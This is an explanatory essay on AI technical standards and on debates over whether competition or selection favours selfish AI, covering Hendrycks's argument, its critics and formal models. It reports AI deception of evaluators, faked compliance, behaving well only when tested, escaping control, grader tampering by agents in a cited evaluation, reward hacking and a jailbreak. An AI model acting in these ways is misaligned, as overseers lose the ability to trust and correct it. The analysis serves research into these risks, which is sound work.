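# Whether technical standards should constrain AI development, and what comparisons with evolution and markets show

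## What technical standards are and how they come to bind developers

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification of how a product must perform, how its makers must design it or how a firm must manage its work, written so that someone can check the product or firm against it. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and how laptops join Wi-Fi networks. Since the late 2010s, standards bodies have also been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI), and people who study AI policy disagree about whether standards should limit which systems developers may build and release.

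Much of the disagreement concerns competition. Some argue that competition among developers works like natural selection and will favour dangerous systems unless rules prevent it. Others answer that people choose which AI systems survive, as breeders choose which animals reproduce, and that competition and rules together made aircraft and other technologies safer. Both arguments depend on what a standard can make a developer do. Following a standard is voluntary in itself, so it binds developers only through the laws, contracts and courts that refer to it.

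### Standards, laws, policies and benchmarks

US federal agencies use the definition of a standard in *Revised Circular A-119* (2020), an instruction from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The definition covers rules and characteristics for products, production methods and management practices, as well as test methods, terminology and formats for exchanging information. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. The international definition, as reproduced by Croatia's standards body, HZN, also requires a standard to be a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". CUDA, the Nvidia software that was long almost indispensable for training advanced models, does not meet that requirement. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, class it as a de facto standard, which a single firm created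 and the market adopted.

A standard is voluntary, unlike a law. The World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, uses "technical regulation" for a document that firms must obey and "standard" for one that they may ignore. A company policy differs from a standard because one firm writes it for itself and can rewrite it at will, so outsiders have no agreed text to hold the firm to. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to compare image-recognition systems. It does not set a passing score, but the committee that writes a standard can adopt a benchmark as the test method and add one.

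Lawyers use the word "standard" in almost the opposite sense. They call "do not drive unreasonably fast" a standard and a limit of 60 miles per hour a rule, an example Mueller and Yoo take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A technical standard is precise, like the speed limit. This precision also distinguishes it from the many published lists of AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, which give developers little to act on until someone turns them into measures that others can verify.

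### Four kinds of requirement

Interoperability standards let products from different makers work together. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry consortium, writes such standards for records that certify where a picture or video came from, so that one company's software can read a record that another company's software attached.

A design standard prescribes how to build a product, while a performance standard sets a required result and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. Standards often combine the two. When Cihon surveyed the field in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), IEEE, the engineers' professional body behind the Wi-Fi standard, was drafting a design standard for fail-safe autonomous systems. The project also planned procedures for measuring whether a system fails safely, which is closer to a performance standard. A rule that an image-recognition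 service must keep a stated accuracy on blurred pictures would be a purer performance standard. IEEE published a standard for testing the robustness of such services in 2023.

Process or management standards apply to the firm. IEEE 7000, from 2021, sets out a procedure for addressing ethical concerns during system design. An auditor can confirm that the firm followed the procedure, but the product may still turn out badly.

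Under the WTO code of practice, standards bodies should specify performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". The usual reason is that a mandatory design removes a firm's incentive to look for a better one. Performance standards, however, need a measurable outcome. Regulators can measure air pollution, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that simple metrics can capture the risks of AI. They also report that the main international committee has so far worked mostly on management standards, concepts and terminology. The committee can do this work without a good measure of safety.

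### How a voluntary document becomes binding

If a committee publishes a standard for testing AI models before release, developers do not have to follow it at first. Several institutions can change that, some with much more force than others.

Standards bind developers most directly through incorporation by reference, in which a legislature or agency writes a rule that names a standard and gives its text the force of the rule. OMB directs American agencies to prefer standards from consensus bodies to ones that the government writes for itself, unless the law forbids it or the choice is impractical. The cited standard can become outdated, since an agency may keep citing an old edition if the new one would raise costs without enough benefit. Many of those who commented on OMB's circular favoured a review every three to five years, which is a long time in AI.

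The European Union uses a softer method, the presumption of conformity. An EU law states essential requirements for a product in general terms. The European Commission then asks a European standards organisation to write a standard that supplies the details, and sets a deadline. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) gives the organisation one month to say whether it accepts. If the finished standard satisfies the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product built to this "harmonised standard" meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show by other means that its product complies. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can withhold, restrict or withdraw the reference. Europe's standards organisations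 are now writing harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

Licensing binds more tightly because a firm cannot operate without permission, and the licensing authority can make meeting a standard a condition of that permission. Cihon notes that nuclear regulators refer to an IEC standard for reactor instruments and controls, but his survey includes no AI example.

Buyers can also make standards binding by contract. According to Cihon, a project manager in the US Department of Defense cites a standard in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and later judges the contractor's work against it. The manager decides whether to use a standard and may remove parts that don't suit the project, so the obligation is negotiable until both sides sign. Large companies impose standards on their suppliers in the same way.

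Insurance is the route with the least evidence. An insurer can charge less to a firm that follows a standard, and Cihon lists lower premiums among the reasons to adopt one. His evidence is a master's thesis he co-wrote on cybersecurity certification, which shows little about how insurers would price coverage for a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time.

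In a negligence suit, which comes after the harm, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care and can compare the developer's conduct with a published standard. Mueller and Yoo stress that compliance is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive, since a court may still find that a careful firm would have done more. A firm can also bind itself by publicly claiming to follow a standard. If the claim is false, the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue the firm for deception.

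Trade law pushes governments, and through them firms, towards international standards. Cihon reads the WTO agreement as requiring governments to use such standards where they exist and are effective and appropriate. The WTO's own summary, *Technical barriers to trade*, uses the weaker phrase "strongly encourages". Either way, the agreement's influence is limited. It does not oblige a country to regulate anything, it excludes services, and scholars disagree about whether it covers digital goods with no physical form. According to Cihon, governments sent the WTO some 25,000 notices of regulatory measures in 2015 and brought six disputes before it.

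All of these routes depend on conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or audit that establishes whether a product or firm meets the standard. An independent certifier sometimes does this, but in other cases the firm declares its own compliance, which a regulator may or may not check.

### Who drafts standards, and what consensus means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national members, usually one standards body per country. They set up a joint committee for information technology in 1987, and one of its subcommittees, SC 42, handles AI. A company that wants to influence SC 42's standards normally joins the committee that mirrors it in the company's own country. That committee can then nominate the company's experts to the drafting groups. IEEE is easier to enter because individuals can ask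 to join most of its AI working groups.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and they also represent countries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is a US government agency. It publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and works on testing and evaluation.

An ISO standard begins as a committee draft, which circulates until the technical committee reaches consensus. It then goes to the member bodies as a draft International Standard and needs approval from at least 75% of those that vote, under the procedure that ISO (2026) summarised in July. A final draft needs the same level of approval in a second vote. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC rules describes consensus as requiring "the resolution of substantial objections", so not everyone has to agree. Cihon notes that committees often reach consensus through small changes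 of wording. This process favours text that most participants can accept. Firms' interests can also influence the result, since several versions of a standard may be technically sound but favour different firms. In mobile telephony, for example, firms earn money from patents that a standard makes essential. Cihon cites an estimate that the American company Qualcomm held about 15% of the patents for 5G and Chinese companies about 10%.

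### What "constrain" means in three cases

Whether a standard constrains anyone depends partly on whether firms would follow it anyway. Cihon distinguishes "network standards", such as those that let telephones call each other, from "enforced standards", such as limits on pollution. Network standards benefit the firms that adopt them because each user gains when others join, while enforced standards require a firm to bear a cost for other people's benefit. Pollution is an externality because it harms people who are neither buyer nor seller, and each polluter does better by ignoring the limit even if all polluters would be better off under it.

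A shared data format, such as one for recording where a picture came from, is a network standard. Somebody has to settle the format, but nobody has to police it, and a developer that uses a different one loses only compatibility. "Constrain" is too strong a word for this. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, sees much of the value of AI standards in this kind of coordination, because different companies supply the data, the base model, the fine-tuning and the finished service, and a standard settles which of them handles what. A law requiring every image generator to attach the record would constrain developers and need policing, because some would rather not attach it.

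How much a required pre-release safety test constrains a developer depends on what follows a bad result. If the developer only has to run the test and publish the score, it loses some time and money but may release the model anyway. If a regulator bars the release of any model that scores below a pass mark, the developer can still build the model, use it internally and keep improving it until it passes. A pre-release test therefore doesn't prevent harm that a model could cause inside the company that made it.

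A ceiling on capability goes further than either. It bars any system above the limit, however safely the system behaves, so developers can comply only by building something weaker. Committees of experts can supply the method for measuring capability. Cihon proposed a standard for assessing AI systems' capabilities consistently across the world, and compared it with ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which serve the Paris climate agreement. ISO's standards cover how to count emissions, but governments decide how much to cut. A capability ceiling would likewise need both a technical standard for measurement and a political decision about the limit.

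### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether AI should be constrained at all, whether standards are the right way to do it, and who should write them are separate questions. A person can want tight limits on AI but think standards are a poor way to impose them, preferring a ban or strict liability. Supporters of standards can also want them to restrict very little.

Cihon's 2019 report, written at the University of Oxford, made an early case for AI standards. He feared that countries competing for AI companies would loosen their rules. He conceded that such races to the bottom are rarely observed, because policy and investment move slowly, but thought the stakes in AI made that inertia less likely to hold. He argued that standards could spread safe practices across borders and give rival laboratories some reason to trust one another. He sketched a process standard under which researchers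 would complete a checklist before starting work, recording the system's specification, the steps taken to make it robust and the methods for checking it. Outside certification could follow, and eventually monitoring of the use of large amounts of computing hardware. He preferred that existing international bodies write the standards, and observed that the leading AI laboratories were largely missing from their committees.

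Cihon's best precedent is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. By 2017 firms held more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. So firms will sometimes pay a lot to meet a voluntary standard, but they did so here for a reputation with customers and regulators, and Cihon says the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. He expected the weakest uptake for standards on basic AI research, which happens far from any buyer who could ask for a certificate, and he thought such standards would not be developed without a deliberate effort by the research community.

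Mueller and Yoo share his regard for standards but disagree with him about how much the state should do. They want private bodies to write the standards and firms to choose among them, with government enforcing the promises that firms make, correcting market failures and keeping the threat of regulation in reserve. They object to mandatory specifications because officials may pick bad ones and then freeze them in place. This objection concerns who should write standards and which policy tools to use, so someone very worried about AI could accept it. The comparison with natural selection, if it is right, gives a reason to constrain developers but leaves open whether a standard would do that better than a licence, a tax or a ban.

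## The argument that competition will favour dangerous AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, developed the comparison with natural selection into a full argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that dangerous AI systems could come to dominate even if many developers are careful and nobody wants that result.

He imagines companies handing work to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. One company tells its agent never to break the law. A less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can and a few things more, so it does better whenever one of the extra options pays. Other companies notice and copy it. Over many generations of software, the market fills with agents that deceive people and gather power, although no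 company set out to build one. The argument behind this story has four premises:

1. AI systems meet the conditions under which evolution by natural selection occurs.
2. Competition between firms and between states leaves people little freedom to choose safer systems over more competitive ones.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature, such as kinship and reciprocity, will not reliably protect people from AI systems.

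Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of them once they are also more intelligent than people. He accepts that altruistic systems might be the fittest, or that people might always control which systems are fittest, but he thinks both are unlikely by default.

### Whether AI systems evolve

Natural selection can occur without DNA. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together sufficient for it: individuals vary, later individuals resemble the ones they come from (heredity), and variants differ in fitness, the rate at which a variant spreads relative to its rivals. AI systems easily meet all three. Developers offer many different models and build new ones from the code, data and designs of old ones, and customers adopt some models far more than others. Hendrycks compares this to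 web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft's replacement for it runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Meeting the conditions does little by itself to show that AI will be dangerous. Hendrycks's list of things that evolve includes car designs, legal systems and musical genres, and he does not claim that all of these endanger people. He also gives a stricter version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must help to cause some variants to spread more than others, and inheritance must not be biased in some direction. AI fits the inheritance requirement badly, because a developer who finds a fault in one model deliberately tries to remove it from the next.

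In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) modelled an extreme case of this, in which programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power those successors receive. Average fitness need not rise in this model, because each program might design a slightly worse successor, so that the whole lineage declines. Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged. Developers come close to meeting the second condition when they keep an older model in service because it works well, so the model gives Hendrycks's critics only limited support.

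### How much choice competition leaves

Hendrycks's evidence that competition overrides caution is mostly historical. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but people could no longer find the reasons for its moves by reading its code. Large language models then developed abilities that their makers neither planned nor noticed before release. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step, developers gave up some understanding of their systems in exchange for performance. Hendrycks adds a hypothetical war in which commanders see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but expect certain defeat without them, and so may rationally accept the risk.

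The history shows that developers preferred performance to transparency, but it does not show that they had no choice. Deep Blue was also safe partly because it could only play chess. The war example is more persuasive, because a side that holds back alone risks ruin. But a company usually survives losing a few customers to a less careful competitor.

In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument overlooks users, who spread the AI systems that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people don't look for ruthless assistants. They can also use what economists call principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's reward to the employer's goals. Cowen suggested that such a contract could get ideal work from an AI that is indifferent to risk and a fair amount of work from one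 that dislikes risk. He asked why Hendrycks, whose estimate of the probability of doom he gave as above 80%, had offered verbal arguments when evolutionary biologists and economists would normally use a formal model. He wanted a model that included both users' choices and their contracts.

Hendrycks offers a partial answer in an appendix to the paper, writing that people mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Critics who compare developers to animal breeders reject this. Calling the process natural selection also does not settle whether it favours dangerous AI, because competition for buyers selects for safety if buyers want safe systems and can recognise them.

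### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or system to propagate its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, by one estimate, a quarter of the lion cubs that die are killed by males that did not father them. The mothers then mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Among AI systems, he expects several traits to help a variant spread. Some, such as being useful, are harmless, but he also expects worrying ones, such as only appearing useful, acquiring resources, or becoming so entangled in a company's daily work that nobody can easily switch the system off.

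Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" very broadly. It covers an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, and one so charming that users grow attached to it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, extends the label to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones. By this definition, a power loom that displaced weavers was also selfish. The claim that selection favours selfishness is then almost true by definition, and it no longer implies danger. Hendrycks says that selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation, because either can reduce fitness. The danger depends on which traits on his list spread fastest, and in particular on whether people reward real usefulness or only the appearance of it.

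Harris works out what happens when the computing power people give a program depends on its true ability plus its skill at deceiving its evaluators, and successors inherit the two separately. Under the copying condition described above, selection pushes both ability and deception to their highest reachable levels. Replacing human judgement with an automatic test would remove the reward for deceiving people, although programs could still exploit flaws in the test. This modestly supports measurable standards.

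### Why kinship and reciprocity may not help

Animals do help one another. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain this behaviour and argues that each would make AI systems kinder to one another than to people.

A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives often carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours such help when relatedness multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost. People share almost no heritable information with AI systems, far less than they share with cows. Selection among groups can favour cooperative groups, but a group of AIs would gain from including people only if people contributed something. Such selection also makes groups harsher to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack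 other troops.

Reciprocity, in which an individual helps those who can return the favour or who have a good reputation, would protect people only while they have something to offer AIs. As a comparison, Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. He also doubts that intelligence would make an AI moral in a way that protects people. The AI would have to discover moral truths by reasoning, those truths would have to be good for people, and the AI would have to act on them. For example, an AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy.

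These points are strongest for AI systems that no longer need people. Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled the period before that in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using the kind of model Cowen had asked for. In their model, copies of an AI are either aligned, meaning they spend part of their resources on a service to people, or self-directed, meaning they put everything into their own replication. People can reward copies in normal times and restore them after failures. The outcome depends on how accurately people direct this help to aligned copies. If they help both kinds equally often, selection eliminates alignment, however much AI depends on people overall, because self-directed copies get the same help without using any resources on the service.

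Alignment takes over completely if (2s − 1) × B is at least c. Here s is the probability that people treat a copy correctly, helping it if it is aligned and withholding help if it is not. B is the size of the reward and c is the loss from being aligned, both as shares of what a self-directed copy normally produces. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. For example, if people are right 80% of the time and the loss from being aligned is 10%, a reward of about 17% is enough. Kinship is therefore unnecessary, as long as people can tell aligned systems from self-directed ones.

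Lo and Zhao also find two ways this arrangement could break down. As AI systems become able to recover from failures without help, they depend less on people to restore them. The burden of checking AI behaviour also falls on those who do it, while everyone benefits, so people may leave it to others. The model therefore supports Cowen's view of the early period. It supports Hendrycks's view of a later period, when AI systems can sustain themselves, unless people still control rewards large enough to make alignment worthwhile.

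### What Hendrycks proposes

Hendrycks recommends combining several imperfect remedies, since he does not expect any one of them to work alone. He says developers should design training objectives carefully, because AI systems exploit loopholes. One agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling the same three targets instead of finishing the course. To avoid committing an AI to one moral theory, developers could have it simulate a "moral parliament", in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and they could use inspection tools to search for hidden plans. Cooperative AI systems, with help from people, could band together against any system that tries to seize power. Hendrycks calls this an AI Leviathan, after the political philosopher Thomas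 Hobbes, and admits that its members might collude against people.

He wants governments to regulate AI before accidents force them to, and to do it as they regulate aviation, where officials approve a new aircraft design before it enters service. His closing advice is to support safety research, avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, and have companies and countries cooperate to end the competitive pressure.

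Approval before release is the remedy closest to a technical standard, but Hendrycks's own account of deception counts against it. He argues that behavioural tests cannot screen out a system that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Volkswagen's software did something similar by cutting emissions only during official tests. An ordinary aircraft cannot change how it performs because it is being inspected. An approval scheme for AI would therefore need to examine how systems work internally, and Hendrycks concedes that neural networks may remain too complex for people to understand.

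Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode is evidence that agents can game a test, but not that market selection caused them to do so.

### A simulated social network

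In *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024) used a simulation to study whether evolution favours AI over humans. They modelled a video platform with 30 accounts, ten labelled AI and twenty labelled human. Each account holds a belief numbered from 0 to 9, posts messages and sees four messages from other accounts at a time. Every 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm shifts the posting strategies towards those that scored best. The score counts views and can include a penalty for posting something the account does not believe. The researchers gave the AI accounts advantages, including more frequent posts, faster evolution, more influence over recommendations and beliefs that never change.

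Without these advantages, the AI accounts received about a third of the views, which matches their share of the accounts. With all the advantages, they received up to 84%, and 95% when recommendations gave the most weight to influence. In a propaganda scenario, the researchers fixed every AI account's belief at 0, an extreme position. When the AI accounts also had all the other advantages, 49% of the simulated humans adopted that belief, compared with 5% when they had none. The figure reached 85% when each account took its beliefs from only a few others. In a larger run with 300 accounts, the pattern of views was similar but beliefs were much more evenly spread.

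These results have little bearing on Hendrycks's conclusion. The AI accounts dominated because the researchers gave them advantages. The AI and human groups evolved separately, so neither could replace the other. The researchers also set the extreme belief by hand, and that alone led 48% of the humans to adopt it, so faster evolution and the other advantages added almost nothing. The simulated humans never chose which AI systems to keep, although that was the first thing Cowen wanted in a model. Bossens and colleagues present the simulation as a way to explore plausible mechanisms and say it does not provide conclusive evidence.

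### The Price equation and a worked example

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, shows more simply what the dispute turns on. Hendrycks cites it as the formal justification for Lewontin's conditions. Let z be a trait and w the fitness of each system. Then, from one generation to the next:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

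The first term measures selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if systems with more of the trait spread faster. The second term measures how the trait changes between a system and its successors, and E is the average over the population. This change is mostly mutation in biology, and includes retraining and redesign for AI. Either term can be positive or negative.

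Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI systems defer to human correction (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). Each round, the number of deferring systems stays constant (a growth factor of 1.0), while the number of non-deferring systems grows by a factor of 1.2, perhaps because they never stop to ask permission. Successors inherit the trait exactly, so the second term is zero. Mean fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is −0.05. The deferring share therefore falls by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to 45.5% in one round, as Hendrycks would predict.

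If a rule bars systems that fail a test of deference from 30% of sales, the growth factor of the non-deferring systems drops to 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, the covariance becomes +0.04, and the deferring share rises to 54.3%. But if the test wrongly passes a fraction q of the non-deferring systems, those systems keep their full growth, and the average for the non-deferring group is 0.84 + 0.36q. That average exceeds 1.0 once q is above about 44%, and the non-deferring systems regain the advantage.

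| Case | Average growth of non-deferring systems | Deferring share after one round |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.20 | 45.5% |
| Rule, no false passes | 0.84 | 54.3% |
| Rule, 20% false passes | 0.91 | 52.3% |
| Rule, 60% false passes | 1.06 | 48.6% |

The 44% threshold applies to a single round. If successors inherit the ability to pass falsely, even a small group of false passers eventually outnumbers the rest, because it grows by a factor of 1.2 each round while the systems that fail the test dwindle. If 10% of the non-deferring systems can pass falsely at the start, the deferring share climbs to about 62% by the sixth round and then declines, and after 13 rounds the false passers outnumber the deferring systems. A regulator who looked only at the first few rounds would conclude that the rule was working. To prevent the reversal, the regulator would have to keep improving the test.

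Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in a version of their model where people penalise the growth of systems they judge to be self-directed. In their example, evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and a system's growth falls by 10% if it genuinely complies, 15% if it fakes compliance, and 20% if it escapes human control altogether. Genuinely compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed systems grow fastest if the penalty is lower, and fakers do if it is higher, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake but never penalise fakers. The benefit may also disappear when the penalties end. If people then treat all systems alike and alignment reduces growth by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting level within 50 AI generations.

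Deliberate design can also outweigh selection. If developers in the market with no rule retrain one in ten successors of the non-deferring systems to defer, the second term of the Price equation is about +0.055, against −0.045 for selection, and the deferring share rises to 50.9%. Lewontin's conditions hold in all of these cases, yet deference spreads in some and declines in others, so the conditions alone do not determine which trait spreads.

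## Domestication and selection by people

Wild wolves and dogs bred by people both meet Lewontin's conditions, but natural selection and breeding produce very different animals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich base *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, on this difference. They accept that AI systems also meet the conditions, but deny that this makes selfish or power-hungry AI likely, because people decide which systems to copy and can choose the ones that serve them.

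### Two senses of natural selection

Charles Darwin introduced natural selection by first describing how people breed animals. In what he called methodical selection, a breeder picks parents with a particular result in mind. In unconscious selection, people change a breed without planning to, by favouring the animals they like. Darwin then asked what changes nature could produce without anyone choosing.

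Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between these cases. His claim that AI systems evolve relies on Lewontin's minimal sense of natural selection, which includes selective breeding. His claim that evolution favours selfishness relies on what happens in the wild, where selection is blind, meaning that no foresighted agent sets the criteria. Dog breeders, by contrast, often kill an aggressive dog or stop it from mating, so meekness and obedience spread. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

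This exposes a gap between Hendrycks's first premise, that AI systems evolve, and his third, that evolution favours selfishness. His premise about competition could fill it, because developers' foresight makes little difference if competition forces them to copy whatever performs best. Boudry and Friederich answer that buyers' wishes, strict rules and liability laws are selection pressures too, and they cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer under competition. Their objection therefore doesn't refute Hendrycks, but it makes his conclusion depend almost entirely on how much choice competition leaves developers.

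The philosophers Boudry and Friederich distinguish domestication from blind selection by who controls reproduction, the test biologists usually use. House cats count as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People decide what to release and what to discard, even when developers use genetic algorithms, which improve a program by repeatedly varying it and keeping the best versions. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

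The test does not measure safety, as Boudry and Friederich stress. People have bred some dogs to fight, and such dogs can endanger their owners. An army that selects AI systems for lethality is also domesticating them. How dangerous a domesticated AI becomes depends on which traits its breeders want and how well they can tell which traits it has.

### Darwinian spaces

Evolution can also be more or less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions. Most animals are near the more Darwinian end of every dimension. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce without mutating. On the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss most fully, AI development is far from where most animals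 are.

| Dimension | Typical case in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes, with some trial and error |
| Accuracy of copying | High, with at most about one error per 10 billion DNA letters per generation | Very high; copying errors may not matter much |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents, so lineages form a tree | Also from rivals and older models, so lineages tangle |
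| Size of steps | Mostly small | Often large, including redesign from scratch |
| Selection | Blind | Carried out by people who foresee some of the effects |

Godfrey-Smith's other dimensions are harder to apply to AI. One is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether a small change in design makes only a small change in success. AI's is probably fairly rugged, since one round of retraining can alter many abilities at once. Another is whether success depends on an individual's own features. AI falls in the middle, since a model's sales depend partly on its quality and partly on its maker's prices and existing customers. The division in animals between reproductive cells and body cells has no obvious counterpart in AI.

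Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row of the table. Intelligent design can guide both variation and selection, and they think selection matters more. A breeder who relies on random mutations can still produce a gentle dog. They conclude that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI, as long as the people choosing want something else.

### Traits that no breeder chose

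Unconscious selection doesn't fit neatly into this contrast. It counts as domestication because people control reproduction, but nobody deliberately selects for the trait that changes. Flattery in chatbots looks like an example, because developers trained models on human approval and people approved of answers that agreed with them.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that produced a trait nobody had chosen. They set up markets of 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer.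 In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for text, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell to 10%, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that worked through a problem in writing got more answers right but were charged more, which drove them out. The surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback, so none of them could have planned these changes.

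In another version, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs this could be chance. If rewording does tend to make prompts more careful, selection in the market that charged for text was strong enough to overcome that tendency. In the Price equation, a negative selection term would outweigh a positive transmission term.

Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that people wrote the market's rules, and that a customer who checked the answers would have stopped paying. But then the experiment is a case of domestication gone wrong, so controlling reproduction is not enough. Selectors also have to notice the traits that change alongside the one they select for, and Pilgrim and colleagues observe that in some fields nobody can check the work, or nobody does. Still, the trait that spread was inaccuracy, which is very different from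 a drive to dominate people.

### Systems that hide their traits

Darwin wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. Boudry and Friederich quote this passage, which points to the main weakness of their argument. An AI system might have situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. Such a system could behave well only when tested, as Hendrycks feared.

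Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with situational awareness would try to subvert its own domestication. But they argue that an intention to deceive presupposes selfishness, so the objection risks being circular. They also say the process would count as Darwinian only if systems became gradually more selfish over many generations and designers never responded. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

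The claim that selection makes AI systems selfish because selfish systems evade selection can fairly be called circular, since it doesn't explain where the first selfish system came from. But evolutionary explanations don't usually need to explain how a trait first appeared. A chance mutation produces the first bacterium that resists a drug, and the drug explains why its descendants take over. Similarly, an accident of training could produce a few AI systems with a slight tendency to mislead their evaluators, which would be enough to start the process.

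In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry has since suggested another source of language models' deceptive output, their talent for continuing a story, which they learned from text by people who sometimes deceive. If he is right, the tendency exists before selection favours it and needs no selfish goal. In Harris's model, too, deception spreads simply because evaluators reward systems that look better than they are. The objection is therefore not circular.

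Boudry's better defence is that AI companies invariably retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a system's fitness. He also cites models' improving scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication works. But companies can respond only to deception they detect, and a system that fools the tests would also score well.

Boudry later argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models do not deceive in the biological sense because, for a deployed model, "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully" it misleads anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that companies select against deception. If companies retrain the models they catch deceiving and keep the ones they miss, success at deceiving does affect which tendencies survive.

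Boudry and Friederich exclude catastrophes in which an AI deceives people without any gradual build-up of selfishness, because natural selection would not be the cause. They admit that this distinction would be little consolation if such a catastrophe happened. The exclusion makes sense in a paper about Darwinism, but anyone writing a safety test has to consider deceptive systems whether or not they evolved.

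### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate resumed in April 2026, when the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI scientist Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a warning in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, whereas in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

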